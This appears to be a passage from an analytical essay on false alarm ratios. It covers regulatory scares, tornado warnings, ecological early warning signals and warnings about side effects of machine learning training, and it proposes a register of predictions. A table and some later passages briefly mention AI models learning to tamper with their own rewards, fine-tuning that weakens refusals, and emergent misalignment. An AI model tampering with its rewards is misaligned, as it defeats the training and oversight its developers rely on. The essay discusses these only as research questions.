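| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm but overlooked others | Nuclear power |
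| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Swine flu |

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the program after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, because they were concerned about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter, so the American vaccinations cannot explain its absence.

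The other three cases have little in common. The United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not do so in people. US regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs, although reviews found the food safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the disease Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before, so this case was closer to a minor effect than a false alarm.

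### Why 4 of 88 is not a false alarm ratio

Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and reports about alleged overreactions. Such sources rarely include warnings that everyone accepts as true or small false alarms that everyone has forgotten. The cases are therefore not a sample of all warnings and cannot be used to calculate a false alarm ratio. The figure of 4 in 88, or about 5%, measures how often a strict review confirmed an accusation of over-regulation.

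The definition also leaves out false alarms that regulators did not act on. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies later found no association, and most of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding. The scare lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine, so Hansen and colleagues did not count it as a false positive. Not all 11 unregulated alarms were false, however. The category requires only that no regulator acted, and it includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

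An invented example shows how much this exclusion can matter. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings. Regulators act on the 200 with the best evidence, and 40 of those prove false. Of the 800 they ignore, 500 are false. The false alarm ratio is 54%, but a researcher who counts only regulated cases finds 40 false alarms and misses 500. Regulators probably do favor warnings with strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner point out that court challenges, cost-benefit analysis and slow procedures make it hard for American and European agencies to act on weak evidence.

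The result also depends on how one treats the undecided cases. Of the 32 cases that the team judged to be either real risks or false positives, 4 were false positives, or 12.5%. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, the share would be 15 of 43, or 35%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often warnings in general are false, since the cases come from lists of alleged false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives (real harms that regulators failed to prevent). But their false negatives come from a collection about late action. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of the 34 case studies in the collection's two volumes describe precautionary measures. The comparison cannot show which error is more common, because the false negatives were collected on purpose while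 the false positives had to meet a strict standard of proof.

### Uncertain risks counted as real

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the team had labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, it had treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence of danger from dioxin, a toxic pollutant. It had also treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and statistical associations that were in dispute as proven causes. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by these criteria, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

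This objection weakens the claim that about a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks, but it does not by itself add to the four accepted cases. A case with poor evidence of risk stays undecided until there is good evidence of safety. If half of the 28 cases counted as real risks were undecided, false positives would make up 4 of the remaining 18 settled cases, or 22%, instead of 12.5%.

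The team also required at least 67% confidence to call an activity harmless but gave no comparable figure for calling a risk real. Evidence of safety is especially hard to obtain. By the time of the 2013 study, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

Hansen and colleagues published a response in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but argued that their method was transparent enough for others to repeat. They remained confident that genuine regulatory false positives were rare. They did not go through Cox's examples in that discussion, so his main criticism still stands.

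### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters avoid most of these problems because they record every warning when they issue it and then check what happened. The US National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, published by its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The service compares these warnings with spotters' reports and surveys of storm damage.

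The National Weather Service's official goal allows up to 71% of the warnings to be false. The service met this goal in nine of the 12 years to 2022, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), which was prepared for the Department of Commerce. Since it missed the goal in the other three years and the share of false warnings fell only slightly, that share has probably been close to 70%. That would be about 2,000 false warnings a year.

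The service also measures its detection rate, the average share of a tornado's duration that a warning covers. It has not met its goal of at least 72% since 2011. Five yearly figures in NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* lie between 57% and 64%. Forecasters miss a large share of tornado activity even though they issue many false warnings.

A false alarm ratio depends on how sure forecasters want to be before they warn as well as on their skill, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean that they lack skill. In a hypothetical set of 1,400 storms, the chance of a tornado is 70% in 100 storms, 30% in 300 and 10% in the other 1,000, which makes 260 tornadoes in all. The forecasters know these chances exactly.

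| Lowest chance that triggers a warning | Warnings | Tornadoes with a warning | False alarm ratio | Share of tornadoes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30% | 27% |
| 30% | 400 | 160 | 60% | 62% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 260 | 81% | 100% |

The forecasts are equally good in every row, so the best choice depends on the costs. If taking shelter costs one dollar for every 20 dollars of harm it prevents when a tornado comes, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tornado exceeds 5%. The forecasters should then warn about all 1,400 storms, even though 81% of the warnings will be false.

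After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, forecasters tried to reduce false alarms and became slower to warn, according to Bewley and colleagues, who cite Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018). The false alarm ratio improved slightly, but more tornadoes arrived without a warning and people had less time to take shelter.

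Even these records are imperfect. A student project in the NWC REU (2025), a summer research program at the National Weather Center in Oklahoma, found that tornado warnings from 2018 had lower false alarm rates in densely populated areas than in sparsely populated ones, and suggested that population influences forecasters' decisions. Another possible reason is that nobody sees some of the tornadoes in sparsely populated areas, so correct warnings there are recorded as false.

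### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where recent warnings had more often been false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio went with 12–29% more expected deaths. These areas may also differ in other ways that statistical adjustments do not fully remove.

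Surveys have given conflicting answers. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their estimates of the false alarm ratio bore little relation to the actual ratio. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of their behavior, which may be inaccurate.

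In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer program. They made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore do little harm if people know the warnings are uncertain.

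In its report for the 2005 fiscal year, NOAA wrote that emergency managers and the media had called a higher false alarm ratio "tolerable" if it brought earlier and more complete warnings. Both groups work with warnings professionally, so they may tolerate more false alarms than the public would.

### Testing warning signs only on collapses

Weather services record false warnings as well as those that came true. Researchers who start from a disaster and look for signs that preceded it have no record of the false warnings, so they can easily overestimate how reliable those signs are.

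In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this mistake to one in a criminal trial. In *People v. Collins*, a mathematics instructor testified that the chance of a random person matching a description was less than one in 12 million. The lower court treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But if the chance of a match were one in 12 million, a group of 12 million innocent people would include one match on average. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

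Ecologists look for statistical signs that a lake or an animal population is approaching a tipping point, after which it will suddenly collapse. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its measurements should vary more widely, and each should resemble the previous one more closely. Researchers have often tested these two signs on historical collapses.

To find out whether this is a fair test, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population in which nothing was getting worse.

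1. Births and deaths occurred at random, at rates that depended on the size of the population. The population normally returned to its usual size, but it was likely to die out if it fell below a certain threshold.
2. The conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching and there was nothing for the warning signs to detect.
3. In 266 of 1,000 simulations, the population collapsed anyway through a run of bad luck.
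4. The researchers selected those 266 and examined the period just before each collapse. They measured whether the two signs were increasing with Kendall's τ, a number that runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.
5. Many of the collapsed populations showed a much stronger upward trend than was typical of the simulations as a whole.

The selection produced this result, because a population that collapses by chance must take many downward steps in quick succession, or it would recover. Such a run makes the measurements vary more overall and makes each one more similar to those just before and after it, as an approaching tipping point would.

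These populations did collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that this doesn't prove the signs right, because a collapse was still unlikely at the moment of the forecast, when the population still had a strong tendency to return to its usual size. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), shows that any unusually large swing can look like a warning sign, even if no collapse follows.

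The researchers did better with a more demanding method. They fitted a mathematical model of an approaching tipping point to the same 266 cases and detected none, though they caution that this method may not be immune either. The safest remedy is to include systems that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) did this for honey bees by checking whether the signs distinguished colonies that collapsed from those that lived. As the title indicates, the signs did not distinguish them well enough for beekeepers to act on.

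### Experts who turned out to be right

The same problem affects *Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy. The book is about experts whose predictions of disaster went unheeded. Clarke and Eddy call them Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke says a credible Cassandra is a recognized expert who relies on data and invites other experts to prove the warning wrong. His examples include the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

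These qualities are sensible, but finding them in people who were right does not show that people who were wrong lacked them. Suppose 1,000 analysts each warn that a different bank will fail, and five are right. All five are experts who rely on data, but so are 700 of the other 995. An author who interviews only the five who were right will find these qualities in all of them. Yet only 5 of the 705 analysts with these qualities were right, or 0.7%, compared with 0.5% of all the analysts.

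Bayesian Investor's *Book review* discusses a book featuring an expert who correctly predicted that Citigroup would nearly collapse in 2008. The reviewer, a professional investor, writes that thousands of equally competent people issue warnings about particular companies, and that he ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. His "thousands" is an impression, not a count, but he loses money if he judges such warnings badly.

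The book discusses some failed warnings, including the Y2K bug and predictions of mass famine from the 1970s onward. Bayesian Investor found it unclear how its advice would have helped anyone avoid those mistakes. He also applied its scoring system, the "Cassandra Coefficient", to one of the book's examples of correct warnings, those about the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and it gave them a somewhat low priority. He expected the authors to disagree with his scores, which suggests that the system leaves a lot to the user's judgment.

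One of Clarke's own warnings would also make a useful test. MIT News reports that he said sea levels could rise by 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075. Even a 6-meter rise by 2075 would require an average of about 10 centimeters a year, roughly 20 times the current rate. The warning is unresolved because he said only that this could happen, and the later deadline is decades away.

To test the criteria fairly, researchers would have to apply them to a large set of warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, then compare the scores with what happened. Bayesian Investor tried them informally on several other warnings, including ones about al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and the "dangers of dihydrogen monoxide", an old joke about water, and answered "maybe" for each.

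## What base rate of false alarms should a judgment of ignored warnings in machine learning use?

Machine learning has no measured false alarm ratio, because nobody has counted its warnings the way weather services count theirs. Anyone who blames a company for ignoring a warning has to assume a ratio, and people who start from a harm and look back for warnings tend to assume, without saying so, that it is close to zero. Until someone measures it, the fairest method is to try several values and see whether the judgment changes.

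### A hundred possible side effects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of training practices could have 100 side effects and that 10 of them turn out to be real. Researchers warned about 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not warned | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Researchers foresaw 80% of the harms that occurred, so a review that covers only those harms makes the developers look careless. But a developer who hears a warning doesn't yet know whether the harm will occur. Of the 26 warnings, 8 (31%) came true, so the false alarm ratio is 69%.

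Bayes' rule connects the two figures. Let h be the share of possible side effects that are real, d the share of real ones that drew a warning, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of the others that drew one. The probability that a warning is true is then

p = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

In the example, h is 0.1, d is 0.8 and f is 0.2, so p is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A review of past harms can measure only d, and the next table shows that knowing d alone does little to narrow down p.

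| Real side effects (h) | Real ones warned about (d) | Others warned about (f) | Warnings that come true (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The review would report the same 80% in each of the first four rows. In the last row, researchers warn about everything and so foresee every harm, but their warnings are useless because an effect they warned about is no more likely to be real than any other.

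The warnings in the original example are useful, even though most of them are false. A possible side effect has a 31% chance of being real if someone warned about it and a 2.7% chance if nobody did. A developer who can test only a quarter of the possible effects should test the 26 that drew warnings.

### The cases in one table

The table below lists 25 warnings from the preceding sections. "Confidence" means confidence in the verdict. Some warnings appear in both a broad and a narrow version because the two had different outcomes. The table omits sycophancy in base models and the sudden appearance of new abilities because the evidence on them is too mixed for a single verdict.

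| Warning | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on narrow new data makes models lose old skills | Came true | High |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals | Came true | Medium |
| Fine-tuning on new facts makes models invent answers | Came true | Medium |
| Training against altered images lowers accuracy on ordinary ones | Came true | High |
| Safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning | Came true | Medium |
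| Post-training makes a model's answers less varied | Came true | High |
| Years of reusing test sets make benchmark scores misleading | Minor | High |
| Feeds cut users off from opposing views | Minor | Medium |
| Feeds make users more hostile to the other party within months | Minor | Low |
| Longer reasoning lowers accuracy | Minor | Low |
| Large batches make models worse on new data | Artifact | Medium |
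| Updates cost GPT-4 its mathematical skill | Artifact | High |
| Even a little AI-generated text ruins later models | False alarm | Medium |
| Aligned models are always less able than raw ones | False alarm | Medium |
| Fairness noticeably lowers accuracy in public services | False alarm | Medium |
| Larger models keep getting worse at Hindsight Neglect and Modus Tollens | False alarm | Medium |
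| Networks with more weights than examples overfit badly | False alarm | High |
| YouTube's recommendations radicalize ordinary viewers | False alarm | Medium |
| RLHF makes GPT-3 worse at language tests | Averted | High |
| Training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse | Averted | Medium |
| Indiscriminate use of generated data makes models collapse | Unresolved | – |
| Larger models keep getting worse at Memo Trap and Prompt Injection | Unresolved | – |
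| Feeds polarize whole societies | Unresolved | – |
| Ordinary commercial fine-tuning causes broad misbehavior | Unresolved | – |
| Models learn to tamper with their own rewards | Unresolved | – |

Six warnings came true, four predicted effects that proved minor, two predicted effects that were artifacts, six were false alarms, two predicted harms that precautions averted, and five are unresolved. The false alarm ratio depends on how one counts the minor effects and the averted harms. Each rule below counts artifacts as false alarms, because the predicted effect was not there, and leaves out the unresolved warnings.

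| Counting rule | False | Counted | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor effects true, averted harms true | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Minor effects true, averted harms left out | 8 | 18 | 44% |
| Minor effects false, averted harms true | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Minor effects false, averted harms left out | 12 | 18 | 67% |

How to count a warning depends on the purpose of the count. Someone judging the people who gave the warnings should count a warning as true if developers heeded it and averted the harm, because those people were right. Someone measuring how often ignored warnings were false has a reason to leave such warnings out, because they weren't ignored. But developers probably heed the best-supported warnings first, so leaving these out also removes some of the most reliable ones. If only a minor effect appeared, the warning should count as false if it predicted serious damage, and as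 true if even a small loss would have changed the developer's decision.

If all five unresolved warnings came true, the lowest of the four ratios would fall to 32%, and if all five proved false, the highest would rise to 74%. Splitting Hindsight Neglect and Modus Tollens into separate rows would raise the first ratio from 40% to 43%.

None of these figures estimates the rate for machine learning as a whole, because the cases come from a search for warnings that seemed to have failed. Suppose researchers had issued 200 warnings and 60 of them, or 30%, were false. If the search found half of the false warnings and a tenth of the true ones, it would return 30 false warnings and 14 true ones, so 68% of the warnings it found would be false. The 88 alleged false alarms in health and environmental regulation have the same weakness.

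### A partial denominator

Counting false alarms properly requires a list of predictions compiled before the outcomes were known. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which rewarded tasks on which larger language models do worse, provides part of such a list. Eleven of its 99 submissions won, and four of those winners still showed inverse scaling when Wei and colleagues tested a larger model. These results don't establish that the other 95 predictions were false.

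But the 88 rejected entries were not all false predictions. McKenzie and colleagues asked all entrants for plots of GPT-3's performance, so many had presumably already seen the decline they reported. Reviewers then scored each entry from 1 to 5 on six qualities: how clear the trend was, how dangerous the failure could be, how much it revealed about language models, how new the idea was, how surprising the result was, and how well the examples covered the task. A task could show a clear decline and still lose because the failure was harmless or earlier work had already reported it.

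Other reasons for rejection are closer to a false prediction. The rubric ruled out tasks that showed no inverse scaling on the private models, and tasks where the decline in performance disappeared when someone rebuilt the task from its description. Without a breakdown of the rejections by reason, it is impossible to tell how many of the 88 fall into these two groups.

The figure of 99 is also too high, because entrants could improve a first-round submission and enter it again. Wei's team counted "over eighty unique submissions", which would raise the share of winners from 11% to at most 14%.

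Most importantly, a falling curve describes existing models and does not predict how future ones will perform. The entry form included an optional request for arguments that the decline would persist after fine-tuning or after training to follow instructions. These arguments resemble a set of dated warnings more closely than anything else in the contest, and someone could now score them if the organizers still have them.

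Even among the winners, the share that held up depends on what counts as holding up. Wei's team still found inverse scaling on four of the eleven tasks, or 36%. But McKenzie's team noted that the larger models still did worse than small ones on three tasks that Wei's team had classed as U-shaped (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA). Counting those three raises the share to seven of eleven, or 64%.

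### When a precaution pays

A high false alarm ratio does not by itself excuse ignoring a warning. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Taking it costs C whether or not the warning is true, and ignoring the warning costs pL on average. The precaution therefore pays when

p × L > C

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, while a wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and the villagers should come even if as many as 90% of his alarms are false, though in the fable they stop coming after two or three false alarms.

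With p = 8/26, a precaution is worthwhile when L exceeds 3.25C. The same threshold follows from totaling C and L over a whole record, as CAWCR does for weather forecasts. Developers who act on all 26 warnings incur 26C, plus 2L for the two harms that nobody foresaw. Developers who ignore every warning incur 10L. Acting gives the smaller total if 26C is less than 8L, that is, if L exceeds 3.25C.

At a false alarm ratio of 50%, a precaution is justified if the expected loss without it, should the warning prove true, is more than twice its cost. At 90% the loss has to be more than 10 times the cost, and at 99% more than 100 times. In many cases a critic can reach a firm verdict without knowing the true ratio. If the loss was foreseeably 50 times the cost of preventing it, ignoring the warning was a mistake even at a ratio of 95%. If the loss was only one and a half times the cost, ignoring the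 warning was reasonable unless at least two-thirds of such warnings come true.

The formula assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only half of the loss, the threshold at p = 8/26 doubles to 6.5C.

Developers can also test the warning first. Suppose the precaution costs $50,000, the harm would cost $100,000, and a $5,000 experiment would show for certain whether the harm is real.

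| Decision | Expected cost at p = 8/26 |
|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 8/26 × $100,000 = $30,800 |
| Take the precaution | $50,000 |
| Test, then take the precaution only if the harm is real | $5,000 + 8/26 × $50,000 = $20,400 |

The loss is only twice the cost of the precaution, so taking the precaution at once would waste money. Ignoring the warning would also be a mistake, because testing it first costs less than either alternative. Many warnings about training are similar, since a small trial run often costs far less than changing how a company trains its main model. A real test would be less valuable because it would sometimes be wrong, particularly if the trial model was much smaller than the final one.

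### What decision-makers can be blamed for

A critic can fairly blame decision-makers for ignoring a warning when the potential harm, multiplied by a reasonable estimate of its probability, clearly exceeded the burden of preventing it. Decision-makers are also at fault if they skipped an easy test or never asked how likely and how large the harm was. American courts often compare the same three quantities when deciding whether someone was negligent.

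Harm that follows an ignored warning does not prove that ignoring it was a mistake. In the example, developers who ignore a warning when L is 2C make the better decision, yet they will suffer the harm in 8 cases out of 26. A review of only those eight cases will find eight ignored warnings and miss the 18 cases in which a precaution would have been useless. A company that ignores a warning when L is 50C has made a bad decision even if nothing goes wrong, although nobody is likely to investigate it.

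The estimates must be the ones available at the time, since hindsight bias makes almost any precaution look worthwhile.

People who issue warnings also have to decide how likely an event must be before they warn, because too many false alarms may lead others to stop listening. Roulston and Smith work out a simple case in which forecasts of every probability are equally common and people follow warnings less often when the forecaster's threshold is lower. If the forecaster warns at 30%, for example, people comply 30% of the time. Even if precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold in this case is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that how people really respond to false alarms is poorly understood.

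Researchers can avoid much of this problem by publishing a probability instead of a warning alone. Someone who estimates a 30% chance that a fine-tuning method weakens refusals does not have to guess how much others could lose if it does. The maker of a medical chatbot may take precautions at that probability, while the maker of a crossword helper may not.

### Three objections to a single rate

One objection is that any base rate depends on the reference class, meaning the set of warnings counted as similar. All three resolved warnings about fine-tuning in the table came true. None of the three about overfitting did, as one was a false alarm, one was an artifact and one was minor. A critic of a company that ignored a warning about fine-tuning could therefore cite a record of 100%, while the company's defenders could cite a broader class of warnings that came true much less often.

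Three cases are too few to support either 100% or zero. A standard remedy is to combine the narrow class with a broad one. If k of n warnings in the narrow class came true, and the broad class has a rate of p that one treats as equivalent to m further cases, the combined estimate is

(k + mp) / (n + m)

With p = 8/26 and m = 10, three true warnings out of three give an estimate of 47%, and none out of three gives 24%. These estimates still differ, but by much less than the raw rates of 100% and 0%. Choosing m and the classes requires judgment, so whoever does the calculation should settle both before looking at the disputed case.

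Counting repeated warnings can also change the false alarm rate for reasons unrelated to how reliable researchers are. After the first paper on model collapse, several publications repeated its claim without new evidence. Suppose that 19 people repeat one of the 18 false warnings in the invented example. Counting every repetition gives 37 false warnings out of 45, or 82%. If they repeat one of the true warnings instead, the rate is 18 out of 45, or 40%.

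The natural rule is to count a claim once, however many people repeat it, and to count it again only if someone adds independent evidence or changes the claim. The press version of the model collapse warning appears separately in the table because it is stronger than the original. The same rule applies when deciding whether to believe a warning, since ten articles based on one experiment are hardly better evidence than the experiment itself.

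The third objection is that a ratio gives every warning equal weight, although some harms are thousands of times worse than others. Suppose each precaution in the example costs $20,000, seven of the eight true warnings concern harms of $10,000 each, and the eighth concerns a harm of $10 million. Acting on all 26 warnings would cost $520,000 and prevent about $10.1 million in losses. Without the severe case, acting on the other 25 would cost $500,000 and prevent only $70,000 in losses, but the false alarm ratio would rise only from 69% to 72%.

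This is a good reason to apply the cost–loss rule to each warning with its own values of p, L and C. However, anyone can make a precaution look worthwhile by claiming a large enough loss. An extreme prediction therefore needs separate evidence for its probability, and a record of mild warnings provides little. C must also include any harm the precaution causes. For example, the 1976 American swine flu vaccination campaign led to cases of a rare nerve disease.

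### A register of predictions

To measure the false alarm ratio, researchers would have to record predictions before the experiments are finished, then compare all of them with the results. Social scientists already do this through the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that has collected 76,313 predictions about the results of 150 studies.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for the site's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. If machine learning researchers are similar, many of their warnings will be right about the direction of an effect but exaggerate its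 size, and a register would produce many "minor" verdicts.

Language models make the opposite error when they forecast machine learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, with about half intended to make the score worse. They then asked five leading models to predict each new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large changes in score. When the score moved by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted a move of about 1.2.

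These forecasts were about the score that the programs were meant to improve, not side effects. So were those in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), in which a system chose the better of two research ideas. It was right 77% of the time on its main test and 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, compared with 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards, but leaderboards seldom record what else a method changed.

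The closest existing work to a register of side effects is *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misbehavior from a model's training data and scores the predictions on 426 combinations of model, dataset and type of misbehavior. But its forecasts come from a system built for the purpose, so they don't measure how often researchers' own warnings come true.

A register for warnings could work as follows.

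1. Laboratories and universities submit planned training experiments, and the organizers choose among them at random. Choosing only the worrying ones would leave out most of the harmless practices, and the register could not then measure the false positive rate.
2. The organizers fix a list of side effects to measure in every experiment, such as lost skills, weaker refusals and invented facts. For each one they specify the test, the baseline and the smallest change that would matter.
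3. Forecasters give separate probabilities that the result will get worse, get better or stay about the same. They don't see any results first.
4. Each experiment records its precautions, and some experiments include a second run without them, so that averted harms do not look like false alarms.
5. The organizers publish every outcome, including null results and experiments that nobody finished.

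The three options in step 3 prevent the probability of "no effect" from being counted as the probability of "lower". *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes a study that at first asked a panel of language models only for the probability that an effect would be higher, and treated the remainder as the probability that it would be lower. If a panel gives 10% to "higher", 5% to "lower" and 85% to "no effect", this method turns the 5% into 90%, so a drop the panel thought unlikely looks like a safe prediction. In the study, this method produced a spurious gain.

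In step 2, a register should score each behavior separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that two models with similar overall rates of misbehavior can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behavior. Some tests also count a loss of ability as misbehavior.

Asking about practices that have drawn no warning would also reveal harms that everyone missed. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that his team had asked a small group to predict the result without revealing it, and that the group did not expect it. A register would make such surveys routine.

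A register of moderate size would be enough. Measuring a false alarm ratio near 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 independent warnings. With only 26, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way. If forecasters warned about 26% of the possible side effects, as in the invented example, the organizers would need outcomes for about 310 possible side effects to get 80 warnings. One experiment could supply several of these outcomes, though outcomes from the same experiment are not fully independent.

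Since the forecasts would be probabilities, the organizers could calculate the ratio for any warning threshold, such as 20% or 50%. They could also check whether harms that forecasters rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time. The records might also improve later forecasts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 experimental records and found that knowledge from past experiments made language models better at ranking new ones.

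Such a register could cover only harms that appear quickly and are safe to produce on purpose. It would give a reliable false-alarm rate for predictions of lost skills or weakened refusals, but not for predictions that a society will polarize over decades or that systems more capable than any researchers can test will tamper. Companies would also have to submit experiments before knowing the results, including some that might embarrass them.
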